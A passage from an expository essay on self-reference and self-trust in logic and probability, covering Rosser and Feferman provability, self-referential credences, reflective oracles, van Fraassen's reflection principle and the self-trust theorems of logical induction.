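The logician J. Barkley Rosser gave a more subtle version in 1936. A Rosser proof of A is a proof of A for which no smaller number codes a proof of "not A". If PA is consistent, a sentence has a Rosser proof exactly when it has an ordinary one. But PA can prove that 0 = 1 has no Rosser proof. Let q be the code of some proof of 0 ≠ 1. A Rosser proof of 0 = 1 would need a code smaller than q, and PA can prove, one by one, that none of these numbers codes a proof of 0 = 1.

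Heck points out that an inconsistent theory may pass the same test, because its first proof of 0 ≠ 1 may come before its first proof of 0 = 1. This can happen, for example, if we add an axiom to PA that leads to a contradiction only after a very long argument.

Solomon Feferman's version changes which axioms count, admitting an axiom of PA only if that axiom and all those before it on the list form a consistent set. If PA is consistent, this rule admits all of its axioms. PA can prove that the admitted axioms never lead to a contradiction, because any proof uses finitely many of them, and the rule admits the one furthest down the list only if the set up to that point is consistent.

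This is like a newspaper that advertises that its articles contain no mistakes, but doesn't count anything with a mistake as an article. Feferman's definition also doesn't describe a machine that checks proofs, because no finite calculation can confirm in general that a set of axioms is consistent.

Neither predicate can satisfy all three derivability conditions, because Löb's theorem would then apply and PA would be inconsistent. The philosopher Michael Detlefsen has discussed whether these conditions are essential to provability. For a machine that acts on ordinary proofs, though, the useful question is whether those proofs can have false conclusions. Consistency statements of Rosser's or Feferman's kind don't answer that. A machine that accepts only Rosser proofs could prove that it will never accept 0 = 1, but it would still need a reason to think that the other sentences it accepts are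 true.

### Repairing the logics of belief

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach avoids Löb's theorem by dropping positive introspection, the assumption that if a reasoner believes A, she believes that she believes A. Positive introspection would follow from negative introspection, the assumption that if a reasoner doesn't believe A, she believes that she doesn't, so Ahrenbach drops that too.

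Ahrenbach proposes two replacements, both for logics that combine knowledge with belief.

- Reasonable Belief: if she believes A, she doesn't believe that she doesn't know A.
- Supported Belief: if she believes A, she doesn't *know* that she doesn't know A.

The second is weaker. Ahrenbach rejects a stronger principle, that whenever the reasoner believes A, she believes that she knows A, because it would restore positive introspection. Both logics keep the axioms that whatever the reasoner knows is true, that she believes whatever she knows, and that her beliefs are consistent. She also knows everything the logic proves.

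Löb's theorem doesn't follow in either logic, but both become inconsistent once they contain self-referring sentences, such as a sentence P that means "she does not know P".

1. If she knows P, then P is true, so she doesn't know P. Therefore she doesn't know P.
2. This is what P means, so the logic has proved P.
3. She knows whatever the logic proves, so she knows P, which contradicts step 1.

This argument uses neither kind of introspection, so dropping both can't block it. A repair would also have to change one of the assumptions about knowledge.

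A logic of belief alone can remain consistent with the corresponding sentence, "she does not believe this sentence". Suppose there are two situations, in each of which she is certain that she is in the other, and the sentence is true only in the first. In the first, she thinks she is in the second, where the sentence is false, so she doesn't believe it, and it is true. In the second, she thinks she is in the first, where the sentence is true, so she believes it, and it is false. Her beliefs are consistent in both situations, but she is always wrong about whether she believes the sentence.

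## Probabilities about one's own probabilities

Let W be the sentence "Your credence in this sentence is below 0.3," and suppose a reader always knows her own credences exactly and with certainty. If her credence in W is below 0.3, she is certain that it is, and therefore certain of W, so her credence in W is 1. If her credence in W is 0.3 or more, she is certain of that, so her credence in W is 0. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so nobody can have this kind of self-knowledge.

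To escape the paradoxes of self-reference, a reasoner therefore has to be a little unsure about herself, not only about arithmetic. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, derives the contradiction from self-knowledge and two modest assumptions: the reasoner gives equal credence to any two sentences that PA proves equivalent, and whenever she is certain of a sentence, she gives its negation a credence of 0. The diagonal lemma provides the sentence W for any language that contains arithmetic and a symbol for her credences.

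Similar situations could arise outside logic. Campbell-Moore adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in which Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. Alice can't fake a lack of confidence, so she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below a half. Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that a rational person in her position should not believe that the outcome depends on her credence in this way. Campbell-Moore replies that this answer doesn't work for W, because the connection between W and a person's credence in it is a theorem of arithmetic.

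Even a little self-knowledge can lead to inconsistency. The sentence "she does not believe this sentence" makes KD45, the usual logic of belief, inconsistent, and *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) gives a matching argument for credences, with "is certain of" in place of "believes". The only self-knowledge this argument assumes is that whenever a reasoner is certain of A, she is certain that she is certain of A. A reasoner may still meet this condition, as long as she isn't certain that it always holds.

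### Accurate but incoherent

Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, which require, for example, that credences in A and in "not A" add up to 1. In "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence" (2013), the philosopher Michael Caie argued that sentences like W can make it rational to be incoherent. One of Caie's two arguments is that coherence conflicts with self-knowledge, and the other is about accuracy.

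Suppose the reader has credence x in W and y in "not W", and wants to minimize the sum of her squared errors. Her choice of x determines whether W is true, so Caie counts only the errors she would make if she adopted those credences.

- If x is below 0.3, W is true and the total is (1 − x)² + y², which is always more than 0.49.
- If x is at least 0.3, W is false and the total is x² + (1 − y)². This is lowest at x = 0.3 and y = 1, where it is 0.09.

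She does best with credences of 0.3 in W and 1 in "not W", although these add up to 1.3. The best coherent credences are 0.3 and 0.7, which have a total squared error of 0.18.

Campbell-Moore rejects Caie's rule because of what else it recommends. The rule doesn't restore self-knowledge. For the sentence "your credence in this sentence is at most a half", it recommends a credence of a half, and 0 in the negation. The sentence is then true, and someone who knew her own credences would be certain of it, but the rule has her give it only a half. The rule also recommends 0.3 for W but 0 for "W or 0 = 1", although the two are obviously equivalent. If we don't rule out negative credences in advance, it recommends −0.25 for "your credence in this sentence is above −0.25 and below 0.5". For some sentences, its recommendation depends on whether we add up squared or absolute errors.

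Campbell-Moore instead follows Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein, who hold that credences are good when they fit the world, and that a person deserves no credit for changing the world to fit her credences. On this view, the reader should judge other credences by her present ones. Suppose these are 0.2 in W and 0.8 in "not W". If she uses them as weights when calculating average errors, they come out best, as any coherent credences would. But this method does not detect mistakes about oneself, such as that of Campbell-Moore's imagined Sophie, who is certain that a coin landed tails and also certain that she is certain it landed heads.

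For people who know their own credences, Campbell-Moore prefers a different calculation. The reader notices that her credence in W is 0.2, works out that W is true, and concludes that 1 would be the most accurate credence. But a credence of 1 would make W false, so 0 would be most accurate, and a credence of 0 would make W true, so 1 would be most accurate again. The calculation never settles on a number, so no credence in W is immodest in Lewis's sense.

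One of Campbell-Moore's solutions describes a reasoner by a set of credence functions instead of a single one. If some functions in the set give W a credence of 0 and the others give it 1, each kind recommends the other, so the set recommends itself. Campbell-Moore also restates the principle of self-knowledge with a truth predicate, as "if it is *true* that her credence is below 0.3, she is certain that it is". A consistent theory of truth can't always allow the step from A to "A is true" for sentences connected with W, so the original contradiction doesn't follow. *How to express self-referential probability* also recommends restating the principle this way.

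The objections to Caie's rule seem strong, since it is hard to see why anyone should give different credences to W and "W or 0 = 1". But the alternative leaves the reader without a definite opinion about W. In *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, Bowen (2021) accepts a similar result and argues that the reader should suspend judgement.

### Certainty within any margin

In their 2013 paper "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász kept coherence and single-number probabilities but gave up a little precision. According to MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), they were looking for a replacement for the truth predicate that Tarski's theorem forbids. Other theories call some sentences neither true nor false, but this can leave many important sentences without a truth value, not just paradoxical ones.

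Let P(A) be a reasoner's credence in A, and let her language contain a symbol for P. The reflection principle in the 2013 paper states that for every sentence A and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

So if her credence in rain is 0.7, she is certain that her credence is between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.6999 and 0.7001. But the principle doesn't require her to be certain that it is exactly 0.7. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a blog post, explains that the principle can't also hold in the other direction, because the paradox would return if she were certain that her credence lay strictly between a and b only when it did.

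This fixes P(W) at exactly 0.3. If P(W) were below 0.3, she would be certain that it was, and therefore certain of W, so P(W) would be 1. If it were above 0.3, she would be certain of that, and P(W) would be 0. She is certain that P(W) is extremely close to 0.3. She gives a credence of 0.3 to its being slightly below, which is what W means, and 0.7 to its being exactly 0.3 or slightly above.

The proof that such credences exist uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. For any coherent P, even one that is wrong about itself, let F(P) be the set of coherent credence functions that give probability 1 to every true statement of the form "a < P(A) < b". We want a P that belongs to F(P), because such a P satisfies the reflection principle.

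We can graph this for W, with the credence that P gives to W on the horizontal axis and the credence that functions in F(P) give to it on the vertical axis. To the left of 0.3, every function in F(P) assigns W a credence of 1, and to the right, every function assigns it 0. At 0.3, the functions must concentrate their probability on values of P(W) extremely close to 0.3, but they can give any probability to its being slightly below. The graph therefore includes the whole vertical line from 0 to 1. The diagonal, where the two credences are equal, crosses this line at 0.3. If we required exact self-knowledge, the vertical line would be missing and the diagonal would pass through the gap.

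Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point for all sentences at once, because the coherent credence functions form a compact convex set and F has the three properties the theorem requires.

- F(P) is never empty, because we can always interpret the symbol for P as P itself.
- If two functions are in F(P), so is any average of them, because an average of two functions that give a statement probability 1 also gives it probability 1.
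- The graph of F contains its own limits. Suppose that P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on approach P, and that Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on, taken from the corresponding sets, approach Q. If P(A) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pₙ(A) from some n onwards. From then on, Qₙ gives probability 1 to this, so Q does too.

The last property depends on the strict inequalities. If the principle used "at most b", P(A) could equal b while every Pₙ(A) was slightly above b, and Q would then not have to assign probability 1 to the required statement.

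### Limits of the reflection principle

No program can calculate credences of this kind. Suppose a program could, and that the credences gave every theorem of PA probability 1. We could then go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and accept either each sentence or its negation, choosing one that keeps the joint probability of everything accepted so far above zero. The result would be a consistent, computable theory that contains PA and decides every sentence, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

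*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which presents joint work with Sam Eisenstat, shows the weaker result that some credences satisfying the principle are limit-computable. A program can print estimates that converge to each credence, but nothing indicates how close the current estimate is.

Replacing 0.3 with 1 reveals a second limit. Let G be "your credence in this sentence is below 1". If her credence in G were below 1, she would be certain that it was, and so certain of G. So her credence in G is 1, which makes G false even though she is certain of it. By the reflection principle she is also certain, correctly, that her credence in G is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on. She therefore believes that her credence falls short of 1 by a positive amount smaller than 1/n for every n she can name.

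No ordinary number is like that. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* concludes that coherent credences that satisfy the principle give probability zero to the claim that arithmetic is about the ordinary numbers alone. Such credences also violate Gaifman's condition, a form of countable additivity. It requires that if she is certain that some number has a property, her credence that one of the first n numbers has it must approach 1 as n grows. She is certain that, for some n, her credence in G falls short of 1 by more than 1/n, but for each particular n she gives this a credence of 0. T₀ in Herreshoff's chain had a similar fault.

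This problem, which seems to be a serious objection to the reflection principle, also affects reasoners who violate that principle. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that no credences definable in arithmetic can satisfy both Gaifman's condition and the other usual requirements for all the sentences of a language that extends arithmetic. Such credences would be 1 for every arithmetical truth and 0 for every arithmetical falsehood. The formula "the credence in A is above a half" would then define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which contradicts Tarski's theorem. Limit-computable credences are definable in arithmetic, so every reasoner whose credences a program can approximate in the limit has this problem.

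A third limit is that a reasoner can satisfy the principle without being able to believe it as a general statement about all sentences. Suppose she were certain of both the general statement and her own coherence.

1. She is certain of G, so she is certain that her credence in G is below some fraction less than 1.
2. By the general statement, she concludes that she is certain of this, and therefore certain of G.
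3. So she concludes that her credence in G is 1. This contradicts G, and she is now certain of a contradiction.

She can't treat the general statement as a possibility either. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that credences that satisfy the principle must give zero probability to the combination of their own coherence and a general version of the principle. The post grew out of a plan to give this combination a small probability and then increase the system's trust in itself by repeatedly assuming that the combination holds. The plan fails because ordinary updating can't raise a probability of zero.

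So a reasoner can know each of her credences to within any margin, but she can't say in general that she does. This is more self-knowledge than one might expect from Löb's theorem, but it isn't the general self-trust a machine would need to approve of its own methods.

### Programs that ask about themselves

In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano applied the same idea to programs. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about probabilistic programs, which can toss coins and consult the oracle itself. Each question has the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" If M always halts with an output of 0 or 1, the oracle follows three rules.

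- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

If M sometimes runs forever, the probabilities of its outputs add up to less than 1. The oracle then answers as if it had divided the missing probability among the possible outputs.

The third rule lets the oracle handle a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Let C be a program that asks the oracle whether the probability that C outputs 1 is greater than a half. C outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the probability were greater than a half, the oracle would answer yes and C would always output 0. If it were less than a half, the oracle would answer no and C would always output 1. So the probability is exactly a half, and the oracle has to answer by tossing a fair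 coin, which makes C output 1 half the time. If we change C's threshold to 0.3, the oracle has to answer yes 70 percent of the time, so C outputs 1 with probability 0.3. The reflection principle gives W the same credence.

A program can use the oracle to find another program's probabilities without running it. It queries whether the probability of an output is above a half, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above a quarter or three quarters, and so on, halving the range each time. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues prove in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that this works to any precision. The search never confirms an exact value, because the oracle avoids contradiction by being allowed to answer at random when the threshold equals the probability.

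The 2015 proof that reflective oracles exist was another fixed-point argument and didn't show how to construct an oracle. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists. They also showed that a reflective oracle can't in general be used to decide which programs halt, because its random answers hide too much information.

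No reflective oracle is fully computable. If one were, a program like C could closely estimate the probability that the oracle would answer yes about that program. It could then output 0 if the estimate was at least a half and 1 otherwise, with certainty in each case. The oracle would have to answer no with certainty in the first case and yes with certainty in the second, so the estimate would be off by at least a half and could not be close.

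### A Bayesian among her own hypotheses

Reflective oracles also solve a problem for Bayesian agents, which assign probabilities to many hypotheses and update them on what they observe. An agent that considers every computable hypothesis must do calculations that no program can finish, so the agent itself is not computable and none of its hypotheses describes it correctly. If it meets another agent like itself, it starts with zero probability on the correct hypothesis about that agent.

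In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", which roughly means that each player gives positive probability to what the others will actually do. Small sets of strategies can satisfy this condition. Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and each expects the other to cooperate until some unknown round, or until anybody defects, and to defect from then on. The best reply to these beliefs is another strategy of the same kind. For richer sets of strategies, most results over the next two decades were proofs that particular approaches couldn't work. Using the set of all strategies fails because the set is too large for any prior to give every strategy positive probability.

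An agent with a reflective oracle can use all the programs that consult the oracle as its hypotheses. Some of these programs fail to halt, but the oracle completes their predictions so that the probabilities sum to one. The agent's overall prediction is a weighted average of the completed predictions, and a program with access to the oracle can calculate it to any precision.

Such a program can also compute the agent's choice of action. Suppose the agent has two actions and its rewards lie between 0 and 1. The program can write a second program that outputs 1 with a probability of a half plus half the difference between the two actions' expected rewards, and ask the oracle whether this probability is greater than a half. The agent is therefore itself a program that consults the oracle, so every agent of this kind has itself and the others among its hypotheses.

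In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player could simulate the other, the first would simulate the second simulating the first, and so on without end. The oracle avoids this regress. If the first player were more likely to show heads, the second would always show tails, and the first would then do better with tails. The only consistent answer is that each shows heads with probability a half, much as if program C had been split between two people. Neither player prefers to randomize, but both are indifferent between heads and tails, so the oracle's random answers to tied questions determine what they show.

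The main theorem of Wyeth and colleagues covers games that the players don't know in advance. For any number of players, there are limit-computable strategies such that, in every computable game and for every ε > 0, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of a best reply to the others approaches 1 as the game goes on. These strategies use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to the player's current credence in it, and acts as if it were true.

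For a known game that repeats forever, they show that ordinary Bayesian players with suitable beliefs approach an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. They say the 2016 paper hadn't correctly solved this original version of Kalai and Lehrer's problem, since it concentrated on unknown games. They also extend limit-computable oracles from programs with two possible outputs to programs with any finite number of outputs, and construct an agent that uses consistent beliefs about its own future actions in place of planning.

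These theorems show that agents can have detailed and consistent beliefs about themselves and about others who are reasoning about them, which W seemed to make impossible. But the theorems hold only in the limit and don't establish how long a game must last before the strategies become good.

Demski has a different objection, which is that a reflective oracle makes trust too easy. The oracle reveals how another program will behave, however long that program would take to run. Suppose a machine that operates canal gates has one and wants to build a successor. It can ask the oracle how likely the successor is to flood the lock, so it doesn't need a general reason to trust the successor's judgement. The Vingean principle excludes this kind of foresight. A limit-computable oracle doesn't help a machine that has to decide today, because the oracle's current estimate may still change completely.

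This objection doesn't affect the results about games, for which Wyeth and colleagues use computability only as a conceptual tool. Demski also grants that reflective oracles gave Bayesian agents a way to represent themselves, which earlier probability theory lacked, but regards logical inductors as more realistic for the problem of trust because they must assign credences before the relevant calculations finish.

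## Trusting one's future beliefs with limited computing time

A machine with a reflective oracle can look up what another program will conclude. Without an oracle, it has to decide how far to rely on conclusions that it hasn't reached yet. Philosophers first studied the human version of this problem. In the 1984 paper "Belief and the Will", Bas van Fraassen proposed that a person should treat her later self as an expert. If Cr₀ is her credence now and Cr₁ is her credence at some later time, the principle is

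Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

In words, her credence in A should be r on the supposition that her later credence in A will be r. Her credence now should therefore be the average of her possible later credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thinks she is equally likely to be 50 or 90 percent confident tomorrow that her train will be late, she should be 70 percent confident today.

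### A sure loss between Friday and Saturday

Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to a person when she makes them but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose that on Friday a woman thinks there is a 40 percent chance that on Saturday her credence in rain on Sunday will be 0.8. Her Friday credence in rain, conditional on that happening, is only 0.5, which violates the principle. A bookmaker who knows these numbers offers her three bets.

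1. On Friday she sells, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains on Sunday. They cancel the sale if her Saturday credence isn't 0.8.
2. Also on Friday, she takes a side bet that wins her 18 cents if her Saturday credence is 0.8 and costs her 12 cents otherwise. This looks fair to her, because 0.4 × 18 equals 0.6 × 12.
3. On Saturday, if her credence is 0.8, she buys a $1 ticket on rain for 80 cents.

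If her Saturday credence isn't 0.8, she loses 12 cents on the side bet. If it is, she loses 30 cents by selling a ticket for 50 cents and buying an identical one for 80, and she wins 18 cents on the side bet. In both cases she loses 12 cents overall, whatever the weather.

The principle still requires clearly unreasonable credences in some cases, which Briggs (2009) sorts into six kinds in *Distorted Reflection*. In William Talbott's example, a man eating spaghetti knows that he will later forget this meal and remember only that he has spaghetti for dinner 10 percent of the time. The principle requires him to have a credence of 0.1 that he is eating spaghetti, even though he can see it. In David Christensen's example, a woman is about to take a drug that makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms, and the principle requires her to be that confident already.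 Briggs adds a case in which someone's standards change. An agnostic expects that a few years among professors who think people may choose their beliefs would make her 90 percent confident that God exists, but this expectation is not evidence that God exists.

A bookmaker could profit from the woman with the drug by buying a ticket on her flying for a cent today and selling it back to her for 99 cents tomorrow. Christensen concluded that a person's opinions at different times don't need to agree any more than two people's opinions do. Briggs objects that planning and inference require a person's earlier and later selves to fit together better than two strangers would. Briggs holds that the bets reveal self-doubt rather than inconsistency, and that the woman's self-doubt is justified.

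A similar betting argument supports conditionalization, the standard rule that after learning E, a person's credence in A should be her earlier credence in A given E. Rescorla (2016) explains in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that some philosophers infer from the implausibility of van Fraassen's principle that all betting arguments of this kind are flawed. Briggs keeps the argument for conditionalization and restricts the principle to people who are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence. Someone who is nearly certain of this should come close to obeying the principle. Van Fraassen (1995) answered his critics without relying on Dutch books. Their examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw losing his judgement when he heard the Sirens.

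Briggs's restriction seems right, but it makes the principle less useful to a machine that may modify itself. The machine would first have to know that its later self will learn properly, which is most of what was in question. Briggs also assumes that the reasoner knows her present credences exactly, but sentences like W, "your credence in this sentence is below 0.3", make this impossible.

### Letting the expert decide

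We can apply van Fraassen's principle to other experts by replacing the later credence with the expert's. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why this fails for experts who may be unsure of their own reliability. Suppose a detective hasn't read the evidence in a case and thinks the butler and the gardener equally likely to be guilty. She knows that the evidence supports a credence of 0.9 in the butler's guilt if he did it, and 0.8 in the gardener's guilt if the gardener did it. Supposing that the evidence supports 0.9 for the butler, she should be certain that he did it, because the evidence would support that credence only if he were guilty, but the principle requires her credence to be 0.9.

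Under a popular repair, the reasoner adopts the credence that the evidence would support once she also knew what it supported. This is too weak. Suppose the evidence always supports a credence of 0.8 in the innocent suspect. The repaired principle is satisfied, because she could work out who was guilty once she knew what the evidence supported. But she would lose every time if she based her bets on the evidence alone.

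Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to let the expert make one's decisions. They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition called total trust. For every quantity X and every number t,

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t,

where E is the person's own estimate. The detective totally trusts the evidence in the first example, where she becomes certain of whichever suspect it favours, and doesn't in the second. The condition is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure.

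The condition has to cover all quantities because a version that covers only sentences is too weak. Dorst and colleagues show this with an example that has three possible worlds. The table gives a bet's payoff in each world, a person's credences, and the expert's credences, which depend on which world is actual.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the bet | 29 | −3 | −13 | |
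| Person's credences | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| Expert's credences in world 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.90 |
| Expert's credences in world 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Expert's credences in world 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The person passes every test of the form "given that the expert is at least 70 percent confident of A, be at least 70 percent confident of A". But the expert would take this bet in all three worlds, and the person expects to lose by taking it.

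Total trust also changes what the betting argument supports. A bookmaker can guarantee a profit by offering a person one fixed menu of bets now and another later if, and only if, she doesn't totally trust her later credences. Van Fraassen's bookmaker varies his menu, offering the third bet only if her Saturday credence is 0.8. Dorst and colleagues are inclined to doubt that a guaranteed loss from varying offers shows irrationality, but they say the question needs more discussion.

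### Prices for unproved sentences

These principles were designed for people who change their beliefs in response to new evidence, but a machine also changes its beliefs by calculating. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires a credence of 1 in every theorem from the start. A reasoner who obeyed it could never be unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced this requirement with a weaker one based on a market. Each day, every sentence has a price between $0 and $1, which is the reasoner's credence in it. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A slow process lists theorems, for example all those with PA proofs of at most n characters by day n.

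A trader is a rule that determines, for each day, how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. The rule for day n must be computable in time polynomial in n, and the orders must vary continuously with the prices.

Suppose a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, and the process later lists "A or B" as a theorem. The shares cost $5 and are now worth at least $10, even if PA proves neither A nor B. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit but its possible losses do not, counting every assignment of truth values that fits the theorems listed so far. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

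### How the algorithm sets its prices

A single trader is fairly easy to defeat if its rule for the day is known. Suppose that, from any starting prices, an adjustment raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping all prices between 0 and 1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and therefore at most $1 in total.

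The algorithm then combines all the efficient traders into one. For each trader on the list, it makes versions with losses capped at $1, $2, and so on. It gives the version of trader k with cap b a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, which keeps the combined losses below $2. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, its version with a high enough cap could too, and so could the combination. But the algorithm sets prices so that the combination never gains more than $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

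This criterion implies many desirable properties. If a short program can generate an endless series of theorems, the inductor eventually assigns the nth theorem a credence near 1 by day n, even if its proof is far too long to have appeared by then. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the inductor learns to assign "the nth digit is a 7" a credence of about 0.1.

The inductor also comes to trust PA in a limited way. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor becomes nearly certain by day n that no PA proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols. It learns the same about set theory, if set theory is consistent. But its credence in the general statement Con(PA) converges to something strictly between 0 and 1, because PA neither proves nor refutes Con(PA).

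### A trader who profits from self-distrust

Logical inductors also learn whether their own prices fall in a given range, such as 60 to 70 cents. For any easily generated series of sentences, the inductor's credence that the nth sentence's price on day n is in the range approaches 1 when the price is inside by more than a small margin, and 0 when it is outside by more than that margin. The margin can shrink towards zero as the days pass, so this is a computable approximation to the reflection principle of Christiano and his co-authors.

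The results about later prices use a rule f that picks a later day f(n) for each day n, such as 2ⁿ. The first result is that the price of the nth sentence on day n is approximately the inductor's estimate, made that day, of that sentence's price on day f(n), with an error that goes to zero as n grows. The inductor can't calculate the later price in time, but it doesn't expect the price to rise or fall on average.

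The self-trust theorem is closer to van Fraassen's principle. Roughly, the inductor's credence in a sentence, on the supposition that its later credence will be above p, is at least p. In the exact version, the supposition is a weight w that is 0 if the later price is at most p and rises steadily to 1 as that price goes from p to p + δ, where δ may also shrink from day to day. For sentences φₙ, the theorem states that

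Eₙ(φₙ × w) ≥ p × Eₙ(w), up to an error that goes to zero,

where φₙ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and Eₙ is the inductor's estimate on day n.

To see why this should hold, suppose that it fails and that p is 0.7. Ticket One pays $1 if φ is true and φ's later price is above 70 cents. Ticket Two pays $1 if φ's later price is above 70 cents. If Ticket Two costs 50 cents, self-trust requires Ticket One to cost at least 35 cents, but suppose it costs only 30. A trader can then buy Ticket One, sell seven tenths of Ticket Two for 35 cents, and keep 5 cents.

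- If the later price is 70 cents or less, both tickets are worthless and the trader still has the 5 cents.
- If it is above 70 cents, the trader owes 70 cents. But Ticket One is now as good as a share of φ, and the trader can sell such a share for more than 70 cents.

If the mistake recurred forever, a trader who kept the stakes small could repeat this and profit without limit. In the published proof, Garrabrant and colleagues derive the theorem from earlier results about estimates rather than by constructing this trader. Those results in turn depend on the absence of profitable traders.

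The scheme is much like the one van Fraassen's bookmaker uses, but the counterexamples don't arise, because the inductor runs the same algorithm every day and no drug can interfere with it. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't cover a later self whose program has changed.

### Why the supposition must be blurred

The trader above used a sharp cutoff at a price of 70 cents, which the rules don't allow. A version of the liar sentence shows why this matters. Let φ be "on day f(n), the price of this sentence will be below 30 cents". As with W, only the threshold is a stable price, and the inductor learns to price such sentences so close to 30 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side the price will fall on.

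Suppose self-trust held for the sharp condition "the later price is at least 30 cents". This condition is the negation of φ, so it has a probability of about 0.7, and a ticket that pays $1 if both φ and the condition hold is worthless. Sharp self-trust would therefore require the worthless ticket to cost at least 0.3 × 70 = 21 cents.

A trader who could act on the sharp boundary would profit from this. The trader gets the worthless ticket for nothing and sells three tenths of a ticket on the condition for 21 cents. If the price of φ is at least 30 cents on the later day, the trader sells a share of φ for 30 cents. That pays what the trader owes on the condition, and the share costs nothing more because φ is false. If the price is below 30 cents, the trader owes nothing. Either way the trader keeps 21 cents.

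But a trader whose orders vary continuously can't sell at exactly 30 cents without also selling at prices slightly below. Suppose the trader sells in both cases. About 70 percent of the time, the trader gains 21 cents, as before. The other 30 percent of the time, φ is true, so the trader has taken in 51 cents but owes $1, a loss of 49 cents. These outcomes average to zero, since 0.7 × 21 equals 0.3 × 49.

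The blurred theorem holds for φ. The weight w is positive only when the later price is above 30 cents, and then φ is false, so the left side of the inequality is zero. The theorem therefore implies only that the inductor expects w to be close to zero, so it doesn't expect the later price to be noticeably above 30 cents. The inductor's credence in φ is close to 0 on the supposition that the later price will be exactly 30 cents, and about 0.3 on the supposition that it will be extremely close to 30 cents. So the inductor can disagree with its later self about a sentence that its later self is bound to get wrong.

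Philosophers can avoid such cases by restricting which propositions they consider. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, states van Fraassen's principle only for "worldly" propositions, not for propositions about the reasoner's own credences. A machine that reasons about its successors also needs propositions of the second kind.

### How much trust this is

The self-trust theorem has the same one-sided form as total trust, with the later self as the expert. As stated it covers only sentences, and the three-world example shows that this can be too little. A more general theorem fills the gap. For any quantity X between 0 and 1, and any weight w that a trader could calculate from the prices up to the later day,

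Eₙ(X × w) ≈ Eₙ(later estimate of X × w).

If w is a blurred version of "the later estimate is at least t", this gives approximate total trust. If w picks out later estimates close to r, it gives a blurred form of van Fraassen's principle, which is more than total trust requires. An inductor's price also has to match its expected later price, which total trust doesn't require either. In the first detective example, the detective's credence in the butler is 0.5, while the average of the credences that the evidence might support is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

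The inductor's trust is weaker in other respects. The theorems cover only series of questions that a fast program can generate. They also allow an absolute error, so they are uninformative about suppositions that the inductor finds less and less likely. If the estimate of w is a millionth and the error might be a thousandth, the inequality holds trivially because both sides are negligible. The theorem that links total trust to handing over decisions assumes finitely many possibilities and exact credences, so it doesn't directly show that an inductor would let its later self decide.

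A more basic limitation is that all these guarantees hold only eventually. If we replaced the prices for the first million days with nonsense, a trader could gain only a finite amount from them, so the sequence would still be a logical inductor. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day.

No program can calculate how long to wait, either. Suppose one could calculate, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. We could then decide whether any sentence A is a theorem by searching for a proof of A while checking whether A's price is ever outside a margin after the day calculated for that margin. If A is a theorem, we eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its price converges to something below $1 and eventually fails the check. So we would always get an answer, but no program can decide in general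 which sentences are theorems of PA.

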